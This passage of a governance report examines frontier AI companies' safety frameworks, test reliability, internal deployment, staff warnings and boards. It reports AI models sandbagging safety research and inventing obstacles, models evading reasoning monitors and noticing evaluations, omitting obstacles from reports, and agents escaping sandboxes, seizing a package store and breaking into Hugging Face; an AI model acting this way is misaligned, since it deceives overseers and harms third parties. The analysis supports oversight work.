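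### How much the frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve companies' frameworks with the standards of industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The researchers, from SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

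They also worked out what a company would score if it copied the best practice that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion. The answer was 54 per cent:

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best of the twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The right-hand column is more informative. Governance has the widest gap, and companies could close much of it immediately, because naming a senior risk officer or involving internal auditors requires no scientific breakthrough. Yet the median score for a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. In risk analysis, even the best practices combined reach only 39 per cent, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that the necessary methods may still be under development.

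Several weaknesses bear directly on the decision to release or stop. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unidentified risks. None reached 25 per cent on stating how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. On the danger of losing control of a model, companies mostly described research they hoped to do. They also tended to write that they "may consider" drastic steps such as pausing development, often without making clear who could order or veto them.

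These scores are based on companies' documents, and a company might do more or less than it promises. The researchers also assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. The benchmark is demanding too, since nuclear power and aviation had decades to develop their practices. Still, outsiders can hold a company only to what it has promised, and it is hard to show that a company has broken a vague promise.

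The rankings are already out of date, because Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026 and Google revised its own in April. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary in the newsletter Frontier Risk, describes the Google revision as an improvement overall. It supports the new set of lower thresholds for less extreme risks, but concludes that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

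### Clauses that let a company relax its own rules

Anthropic's rewritten policy removed the industry's best-known promise to stop development. The earlier policy set out the safeguards required at each level of capability and, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, included a commitment to pause development. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a "binary trigger" that required the company to stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. An executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

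Anthropic's current policy separates what the company will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations alone. It does promise to delay development if necessary in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither situation covers a close race against at least one careless rival, when the commercial pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but it does not commit to doing so.

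OpenAI and Google also take rivals' releases into account. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, says that the company may adjust its requirements, subject to several conditions, if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google treats rivals' models as one factor in deciding whether a risk is acceptable. It reasons that releasing its own model adds little danger if a similar one with weaker protections is already public.

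| Company | What can loosen its rules | What still restrains it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its promise to delay lapses if it loses a clear lead, unless all its competitors have strong safety measures | The board and the Trust must approve a risk report that leans heavily on comparisons with rivals, and the report must explain the reasoning |
| OpenAI | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI must confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective |
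| Google | Similar models are already public with weaker safeguards, or the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks | An internal governance function must find the remaining risk acceptable |

None of the three clauses gives outsiders a vote on the decision. OpenAI's is the strictest as written, because it requires a public announcement and sets a condition about overall harm. Google's is the least strict, because it treats the comparison as part of an ordinary release decision.

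One serious argument for such clauses is that if a careless competitor already sells a model that can help build a weapon, a careful company may prevent very little harm by withholding its own. Anthropic adds that when careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. But every company can make this argument at once. If each releases its model because it adds little risk to what is already available, the least careful company's protections become everyone's reference point. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry in this way.

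The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and relying on arguments that seemed reasonable to itself. He still preferred that the company drop its commitments openly rather than break them silently. The episode shows how a voluntary rule can fail without anyone breaking it. Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the policy, published the new version, and was no longer bound by the old promise. An airline that found an FAA rule too costly could lobby against it but could not repeal it.

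### Tests that mislead

All of these decisions depend on test results, and in 2026 developers themselves published several reasons to trust the results less.

Models may behave differently when they detect a test. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, showed more signs of knowing that it was under evaluation. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Signs of awareness do not prove that a model is behaving well only for the test, but they make its good behaviour there weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

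A model may also do less than it can. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks that differed only in their stated purpose, the model completed about 16 per cent of the graded items when researchers described the work as capabilities research, and about 10 per cent when they described it as safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. The drop accompanied signs that Astra had ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thought that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks. Its monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and it did not find the exact cause.

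This test did not measure dangerous capabilities, so it does not show that Astra hides any. But the argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability assumes that the model tried its best when tested. If a model held back and scored a third lower on a weapons test, the company might place it below a threshold it had crossed. Researchers could measure the gap in Astra's performance because they had two matched sets of tasks, which a routine capability test does not provide.

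The test can itself be dangerous, as the four break-ins by Claude models showed. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explains that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the misconfiguration was only partly to blame, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

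A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. In these incidents, however, the models believed what Anthropic had told them and behaved worse. What a model believes about its situation affects the result either way, and developers cannot reliably determine what it believes. In its own framework, Anthropic declines to guarantee its protections against misaligned models, partly because models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

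### Models at work before release

A company's own staff may also have been using a model for weeks or months before the company decides whether to sell it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this internal deployment, and points out that the most advanced models will always exist first inside the companies that build them.

Internal models often have fewer restrictions than the public versions. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that companies use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for research. Staff may also give a model access that outside customers could not, letting it read private code, change experimental code or start training runs. Stix and colleagues worry most about a misaligned model that helps to build or test its successors, because it could pass its faults on to them. This damage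 would occur before any release review began.

The frameworks cover internal use unevenly. Google requires its review before "high-risk" internal use of models that reach its thresholds for AI research. For weapons and cyberattacks, it requires deployment safeguards only before external release, because it considers background checks and access restrictions adequate for insiders. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, so the model can be in use before the public knows about it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, covers internal models "in some cases", where the risk is that a model might get around oversight.

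Outsiders have little chance of filling the gaps. Customers and researchers report problems with a public model, but nobody outside the company sees an internal one. Kwon and Casper contrast this with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors at nuclear plants. In a review of how other industries handle dangerous products before sale, Stix and colleagues found that rules for biological agents and new chemicals commonly restrict who may use them, even inside the laboratory. They recommend that AI companies test a model for covert pursuit of its own aims before staff start using it, and that a dedicated internal board supervise that use.

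In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced an experiment in which the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The delay gives testers some time with the model before researchers use it to speed up work on the next one.

### When companies have held back

Developers do sometimes stop. In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The pause lasted two weeks, which OpenAI used to strengthen its research environments and monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it announced the pause. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". The pause followed a public and embarrassing incident, so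 it is hard to tell how much the company would have done without one.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that an internal test can stop a product. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but gave it up when it was nearly ready, even though competitors were close behind. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, cites the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the plan was dropped because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

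The sacrifice was limited, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, though, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. OpenAI judged these results good enough for release and may well have been right, but it had set the standard, run the tests and graded the results itself.

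Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Its framework did not clearly require either step, so the delay depended on the judgement of the company's leaders.

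The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One plausible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work continue during the delay. A joint pause would include competitors, but competition law makes one risky to arrange. The estimate comes from a model of a very uncertain process, and it measures only time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix a weakness that would otherwise have gone into its next model, the delay could be far more valuable than a postponement of two or three days. Outsiders will find that hard to judge because they cannot see what the weakness was.

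## Safety teams, internal audit and staff warnings

OpenAI and Anthropic could hold back their models in 2026 only because someone had told their leaders about a problem. The first person to notice a problem is usually an engineer with no authority to stop a project, and the report passes through several other people before it reaches someone who can. The three lines model is meant to get reports to those people. Those who build and test the product (the first line) report problems to a separate safety or risk team (the second), while internal audit (the third) reports to the board rather than to the managers it examines.

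### From the engineer to the board

Suppose an engineer testing a model in a sandbox, a computer environment meant to be sealed off from the outside world, finds that the model has reached the internet. The company plans to launch the model in three weeks.

| Who has the finding | What should happen | How the finding gets softened, delayed or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer (first line) | Records it and reports it that day | Blames a faulty test, reruns it and keeps the clean result |
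| Team leader (first line) | Sends it to the safety team | Patches the one gap in the sandbox and closes the case |
| Safety team (second line) | Rates its severity and recommends a pause | Sees only a summary, or treats a fault in the model as a fault in the network |
| Executives | Decide what to do and tell the board | Postpone the decision until after the launch |
| Internal audit (third line) | Checks how the others handled it | Arrives months later, or finds no record to check |
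| Board committee | Asks for evidence and makes sure that someone fixes the problem | Gets one line in a long report |

A serious finding can fail to reach the board even if nobody in the table lies. If each of the first four passes it on intact nine times out of ten, the board hears about it 0.9⁴ of the time, or about 66 per cent. A direct route from the engineer to the board that worked only half the time would raise the figure to about 83 per cent, provided that it did not fail for the same reasons as the normal route.

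### How OpenAI lost track of a warning

In May 2026 OpenAI was training research models that worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own. They ran in sandboxes, many of which had no internet access, but they could reach an internal store of software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents began leaving files there for one another. In the first note, on 12 May, an agent asked for a missing file. By 26 May agents had also exploited a flaw in the store to reach the internet. Around that time an internal team saw an agent using the store as a message board and noticed internet access that the company had not allowed.

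On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to agents that were using the message board during a test of their hacking ability, and advised that the test did not have to stop. A week later, heavy agent activity crashed the store. The security team discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the store. The team then rebuilt it and let the tests resume on 7 July. In its technical report, OpenAI admits that the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for that response.

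The agents were back on the internet within a day. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, looking for solutions to their test. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that they ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI staff first saw the warning signs more than six weeks before the break-in and looked into them again two weeks before it.

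Part of the trouble was how OpenAI classified the problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the incident mainly as a security issue, and only later as the result of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. A security engineer will close a hole once it is found, but a model that is looking for holes will probably find another, as happened after the store was back in service.

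The New York Times reported on 29 September that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives with safety concerns. According to the passage reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), they feared that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives told them that the tests needed to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The workers said that no extra security measures followed.

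Their warning identified a real weakness, because OpenAI's monitoring did not cover these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI improved the monitors with hindsight while investigating the incident. The emails alone also do not prove that executives should have foreseen the break-in, because it is unclear how many similar warnings they had received that were not followed by an incident. But the employees asked for more monitoring, which would have cost far less than stopping the tests.

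OpenAI is now writing rules for how severe a sign must be before staff escalate it, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. These rules deal well with the failures of May, June and July, when information did not reach the right people. They would help less in a case like the emails, where the right people heard the warning but preferred to keep to the schedule.

Even OpenAI's admission varied in strength between two documents published the same day. In its blog post, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but in the technical report it wrote only that they "could have". The commentary *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* points out the difference.

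### How warning signs become normal

People who see the same warning repeatedly, without a disaster, tend to stop treating it as a warning. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this the normalisation of deviance after studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was not supposed to damage them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found a ring that gas had partly eroded. They calculated that a ring could lose more material and still seal, and accepted the risk. Later flights came back with more damage, and each safe return seemed to confirm the calculation.

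By 1985 most space shuttle flights showed some damage to the O-rings that sealed the booster joints. On the night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued that the rings might not seal in the cold. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The launch went ahead, and all seven astronauts died. One of the engineers later complained that they had been asked to prove the launch unsafe, when normally they had to prove that it was safe.

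NASA and Thiokol went from accepting no erosion to accepting a great deal of it in small steps, and nobody at either organisation chose to accept the whole change. NASA is a government agency, so private ownership is not the cause, though a commercial deadline adds to the pressure. OpenAI has not explained why its on-call staff let the June test continue. They may have grown used to the agents' behaviour, but that is a guess. By then the message board had existed for more than six weeks without visible harm.

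One defence is to write down the limit before testing starts and require someone outside the project to approve any change. This works only if that person can refuse without being penalised.

### What makes an internal check independent

Whether an internal reviewer can refuse depends on whom the reviewer reports to, who controls the budget, whether managers can dismiss the reviewer, what evidence the reviewer can see, and whether the reviewer can stop the work. The leading AI companies have disclosed a little about each.

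The head of safety should not report to the executive whose success depends on the launch. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses models and safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who can decline them. A board committee oversees safety practices. 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report, reports that employees described the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer as making many of the daily security decisions. A president has to weigh security against the company's other goals. Anthropic's chief executive, who has a say in the final decision on risk, faces the same conflict.

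A safety team's budget is hard to check. In 2023 OpenAI promised its team for controlling superhuman AI systems a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Fortune reported in 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received it. Such a promise helps only if someone outside the team's management can see whether the company kept it.

In October 2026, news emerged that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, which raised the question of how well such staff are protected from dismissal. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident. He said the company told him verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with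 METR. The third, Jasmine Wang, said she was told she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it.

OpenAI disputes this account. It said an investigation found that all three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company has not published the details, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, even if they work on safety, but OpenAI investigated the matter, judged it and carried out the dismissals itself. The three wrote that colleagues were now afraid to speak up, and the firings could have that effect even if OpenAI had good grounds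 for them. A company could reduce the problem by requiring a board committee to approve the dismissal of senior safety staff, as banks often do for the head of internal audit.

OpenAI has improved access to evidence since the summer. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. The alerts go to research and security staff, so an internal auditor would still need separate access to the logs to judge how those staff respond.

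OpenAI's disclosures are strongest on the power to stop work. Staff who receive the most severe alerts can pause or end the work without first persuading an executive. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, another commentary, also credits the company with taking a misaligned internal model offline while it built new safeguards. The power to approve a restart matters just as much, because in July the tests resumed two days after staff opened a security incident.

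### OceanGate and the Titan

OceanGate, a small US company that took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic, shows what can happen when almost none of these protections exist. Its founder and chief executive, Stockton Rush, wanted a submersible lighter and cheaper than existing ones. The company built the Titan's hull from carbon fibre, which the BBC says nobody had used for a deep-diving submersible before. Carbon fibre can delaminate under pressure, meaning its layers separate. According to The Jerusalem Post, the Titan repeatedly dived to about 3,800 metres with a window rated for 650.

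Submersible builders usually ask a classification society, an independent body of marine engineers, to check the design and inspect the construction. OceanGate did not, and argued publicly that outside approval was too slow for a new design. In January 2018 its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, gave the chief executive, Stockton Rush, a written list of defects and asked for a proper inspection of the hull. OceanGate fired Lochridge within days. He then used a federal whistleblower process that Coast Guard investigators later judged ineffective. That spring, more than 30 specialists signed a letter warning Rush that his approach could end in catastrophe, but OceanGate carried on without classification.

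The company relied instead on sensors that detected the sound of cracking and measured strain in the hull. Its first hull was damaged in testing, and OceanGate built a second. At the end of the Titan's 80th dive, in July 2022, passengers heard a loud bang. Rush said the vessel had shifted in its frame. The sensor data later showed that the hull had delaminated, but OceanGate kept using the Titan. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) records that the company did not act on the data, carried out no preventive maintenance and did not store the vessel properly before the next season. On 18 June 2023 the hull imploded on the way to the Titanic, killing Rush and the four others on board.

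Two federal investigations explain the ignored data somewhat differently. The Coast Guard's board listed a toxic workplace culture among the causes. It found that OceanGate dismissed senior staff and used the threat of dismissal to discourage others from raising concerns (Salina Post, 2025). The National Transportation Safety Board put more weight on bad engineering. It concluded that the company analysed the data wrongly and so did not know that the Titan needed to leave service immediately after dive 80 (Good Morning America, *NTSB blames OceanGate's inadequate engineering process*). The two explanations are compatible, because a company that has driven out its critics has fewer people left who might catch a mistake in the analysis.

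Past success probably made the mistake easier to make. In the two years before it was lost, the Titan completed 13 dives to the Titanic. That record is consistent with a chance of fatal failure as high as one in five per dive, even before allowing for a hull that weakens with use.

OceanGate is close to a pure case of private engineering governance. The Titan dived in international waters, and the company called its customers "mission specialists" rather than passengers. Investigators blamed weak US and international rules as well as the company. According to Marine Technology News, the factors in their report included the lack of a designated director of safety and the overriding of established authority. Rush also set the thresholds for the hull alarm himself and opposed an audible one. He had every reason to want the Titan to be safe because he was on board, so his death is strong evidence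 that a company can misjudge a risk even when its leader bears the harm.

OceanGate was a small firm controlled by one man, whereas large AI developers have far more safety staff and more layers of management. Those layers make it harder for one person to suppress a warning, but they also add places where one can get lost.

### Channels for staff, and who uses them

AI companies have set up ways for staff to raise concerns outside the normal chain of command. OpenAI runs a hotline that accepts anonymous reports and published its policy on raising concerns in 2024. In its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy, protection from retaliation, and a way to take complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to the board. California law now requires large developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel.

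Confidentiality agreements can prevent many staff warnings. Companies have good reasons to protect model weights and security details, but a broad agreement also covers evidence of danger. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise the company, and under its paperwork, those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. It dropped the demand after the news site Vox reported it. In the October 2024 policy, Anthropic promised not to use clauses against criticising the company to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly.

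There is little public evidence on how often AI staff use internal reporting channels. In other industries, Stubben and Welch studied more than a million internal reports at US companies and found that companies whose staff reported more later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. This suggests that frequent reporting is a good sign, though most of those reports concerned ordinary workplace complaints rather than catastrophic risks. Without revealing any secrets, AI companies could publish how many safety reports they receive and how many changed a decision.

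Outsiders mostly learn of staff warnings when they are made public. In September 2026 a researcher named Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public letter. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that a senior colleague openly agreed with the warning. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that the letter was viewed more than 100 million times within days and led three senators with opposing views on AI to back the same bill. Staff have also changed a company's course without resigning. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2021) recounts how Google left Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone video, after workers leaked information about it and then signed an open letter against it.

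These cases are a skewed sample, because internal reports that succeed leave no public record. Still, the Google workers needed the press to get their way. They were also objecting to the purpose of a contract, which people can understand without technical evidence. A researcher worried about one test result would find it much harder to rally thousands of colleagues.

### Do insiders see problems sooner?

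Defenders of private governance can reply, largely correctly, that no inspector would have spotted these problems as early as the staff did. Lochridge listed the Titan's defects more than five years before it imploded, and OpenAI staff noticed the message board in the month it appeared. A visiting inspector would have had to check the right file store in the right week to find the board that early.

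However, outsiders sometimes discover a problem before insiders do. Booth (2026) recounts in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face discovered the attack and reported it to the police before it knew who was responsible. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July.

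Seeing a problem early is also of little use if the people who see it cannot get anyone to act, and a regulator can help most with this. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission takes safety allegations directly from plant workers. Although it had resident inspectors at Peach Bottom, it learned about the sleeping operators there through a tip, and it shut the reactors down within days. Inspectors do not have to notice a problem before the staff do, because the staff can report it to them. OpenAI's two worried employees had no equivalent body to call. The White House task force's planned early-warning system would take reports from AI companies, but the announced plans do not mention reports from their staff.

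## Boards of directors and corporate structure

OpenAI's board of directors had the legal power to overrule the executives who heard the two worried employees and kept to the schedule. In most US companies the shareholders elect the directors, the directors appoint the chief executive, and the chief executive runs the business. A board can therefore dismiss a chief executive who takes too many risks. It can also set limits that managers may not exceed without its approval, have auditors report to it directly, and refuse to let a product go on sale.

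A board's power to delay a launch can depend on financial preparation. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that before a board approves a launch, it should ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay: which computing bills would continue, what the company has promised customers, and what would happen to managers' pay. If a delay would cause a financial crisis, the board has little real power to order one. Sharma also wants anyone who overrides a pause to record their name and reasons before the release.

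Directors can see very little for themselves. Most have other jobs, meet a few times a year, and read papers written by the managers they supervise. The Hugging Face break-in came only about six weeks after the first warning signs at OpenAI, so a board that met every three months could have missed the whole episode. A board can reduce its dependence on managers by requiring immediate notice of any breach of the limits it has set, meeting the head of safety without the chief executive present, and hiring its own experts. Delaware law, under which most large US companies are incorporated, requires much less of boards.

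### Blue Bell and Boeing

The duty of oversight dates from a 1996 Delaware case about Caremark, a health-care company. Patrick Meson, an investment bank's in-house lawyer, traces its history in a guest article on The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' liability. Directors can breach the duty by making no attempt to set up a reporting system, or by consciously ignoring warnings from an existing one. A breach requires bad faith, so carelessness is not enough. In 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that the duty of oversight is part of the duty of loyalty. Companies commonly excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but they cannot do so for disloyalty.

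Directors' duty of oversight seemed to have little force until a case over contaminated ice cream. In 2015 an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, killed three people who had eaten products made by Blue Bell Creameries of Texas. The company recalled all its products, shut all its plants and laid off more than a third of its staff, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. A shareholder sued the directors. VanHofwegen's case brief, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, records that managers had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak, and that the shareholder found no mention of them in the board's minutes.

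The directors answered that Blue Bell had safety manuals, commissioned occasional audits and had to meet government food-safety rules, but all those checks operated below the board. A lower court dismissed the claim, and the Delaware Supreme Court revived it in 2019. Blue Bell made only ice cream, so food safety was "mission critical", yet the board had no committee for it, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The court required directors to make a good-faith effort to create a board-level monitoring system, but did not prescribe its design or require it to succeed.

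In 2021 a Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing, whose shareholders had sued after two crashes of the 737 MAX airliner. Meson recounts that Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, received no regular safety reports and failed to act after the first crash. The judge let the main claim against the directors proceed. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, another judge held that senior executives also owe a duty of oversight within their own areas of responsibility.

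Neither the Blue Bell nor the Boeing case reached trial, so no court found that the directors had broken their duty. Blue Bell's directors settled for $60 million and Boeing's for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. The money went to the companies because shareholders in this kind of lawsuit sue on the company's behalf. The families of the dead had to bring their own claims. In the hypothetical $500 billion disaster, the Boeing settlement would equal less than 0.05% of the harm.

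Directors are still rarely held liable, mainly because bad faith is hard to prove. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) repeats an old judicial description of such claims as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". The shareholder has to show that the directors knew they were failing in their duty. The evidence usually comes from the company's own records, and in 2025 Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect them. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, lets a listed company block such suits by anyone who holds less than 3 per cent of its shares. At the $1.77 trillion valuation that *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026) gives for SpaceX's stock-market debut, a 3 per cent stake would be worth about $53 billion.

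A board that meets regularly about safety and keeps minutes is largely protected against the charge that it had no oversight system. The independent committee promised in the Joint Commitment would therefore protect the directors from lawsuits even if it did its job badly.

### When a danger breaks no law

Blue Bell and Boeing both worked under detailed safety laws. Delaware courts have been much less willing to hold directors responsible for a danger that no law forbids. The best illustration is SolarWinds, a software company. In 2020 it emerged that hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates, which went out to as many as 18,000 customers. Shareholders complained that the board had heard no report on cybersecurity for more than a year before the attack became public. A Delaware judge accepted that cybersecurity was vital to the business, but he dismissed the case in 2022 because the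 directors had not let the company break any law and had made committees responsible for the subject, even if those committees had worked poorly. He left open the possibility of liability in an extreme case.

Courts leave lawful business decisions to directors who make them honestly, because shareholders want companies to take risks and judges are badly placed to say afterwards which ones were foolish. But directors who knowingly break the law for profit are disloyal, even if the company makes money. Meson takes the broader view that directors' duty covers any risk at the core of the business, including AI that performs a critical function. Boards would be wise to act on that view, but the SolarWinds decision does not support expecting courts to impose liability that broadly.

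A board's duty of oversight can reinforce public rules, but it does not create them. If no law limits the risk, directors of an AI developer probably do not breach this duty when they hear that a new model carries a 1 per cent yearly chance of a disaster, discuss it at length, and approve the release because the profits are large. Existing laws will sometimes apply, and new ones can extend the duty. California, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A board that ignored reports of violations would be tolerating illegal conduct, which is the situation the duty covers best.

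### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and the commercial arm of OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a legal form that changes what directors may aim for. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may give some weight to the public but are ultimately supposed to serve the shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

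Public benefit corporation status protects a board that gives up profit for safety but does little to make it do so. Delaware's statute requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests with the company's stated public benefit and the interests of people it affects. However, directors owe no duty to those people, and only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. They need 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A court will uphold an informed and disinterested decision unless no person of sound judgement would have made it. People injured by an AI system can still seek damages under ordinary law, but they cannot ask a judge to make the directors give their safety more weight. The company has to report on its public benefit only every two years, and only to its shareholders.

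McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) argue in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, a Lawfare article, that a benefit corporation can use the public interest as a pretext while pursuing profit. They see more promise in changing who chooses the directors, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the month before, describes two special shares that carry votes but no right to profits. One belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, and lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The other, held by a company that Anthropic's seven co-founders own, carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

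Anthropic's trust chooses four of the company's seven directors, and the founders' share normally decides the other three. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most of the founders cannot agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. The founders' share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company. Public investors therefore have almost no influence. This shields Anthropic from shareholders who would put profit before safety, but also from those who want it to be more careful.

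If Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to release a profitable model that the safety team considered dangerous, he and the Responsible Scaling Officer would make the decision. The board and the trust can each veto a release only where the risk report relies heavily on comparisons with rivals, and even that power comes from a company policy. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit requirement for such decisions to go to the board.

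The board can still step in and, if necessary, dismiss Amodei. In October, the members of its safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. If the directors do nothing, the trust can replace those it elected. The trust cannot stop the release, however, because the filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026).

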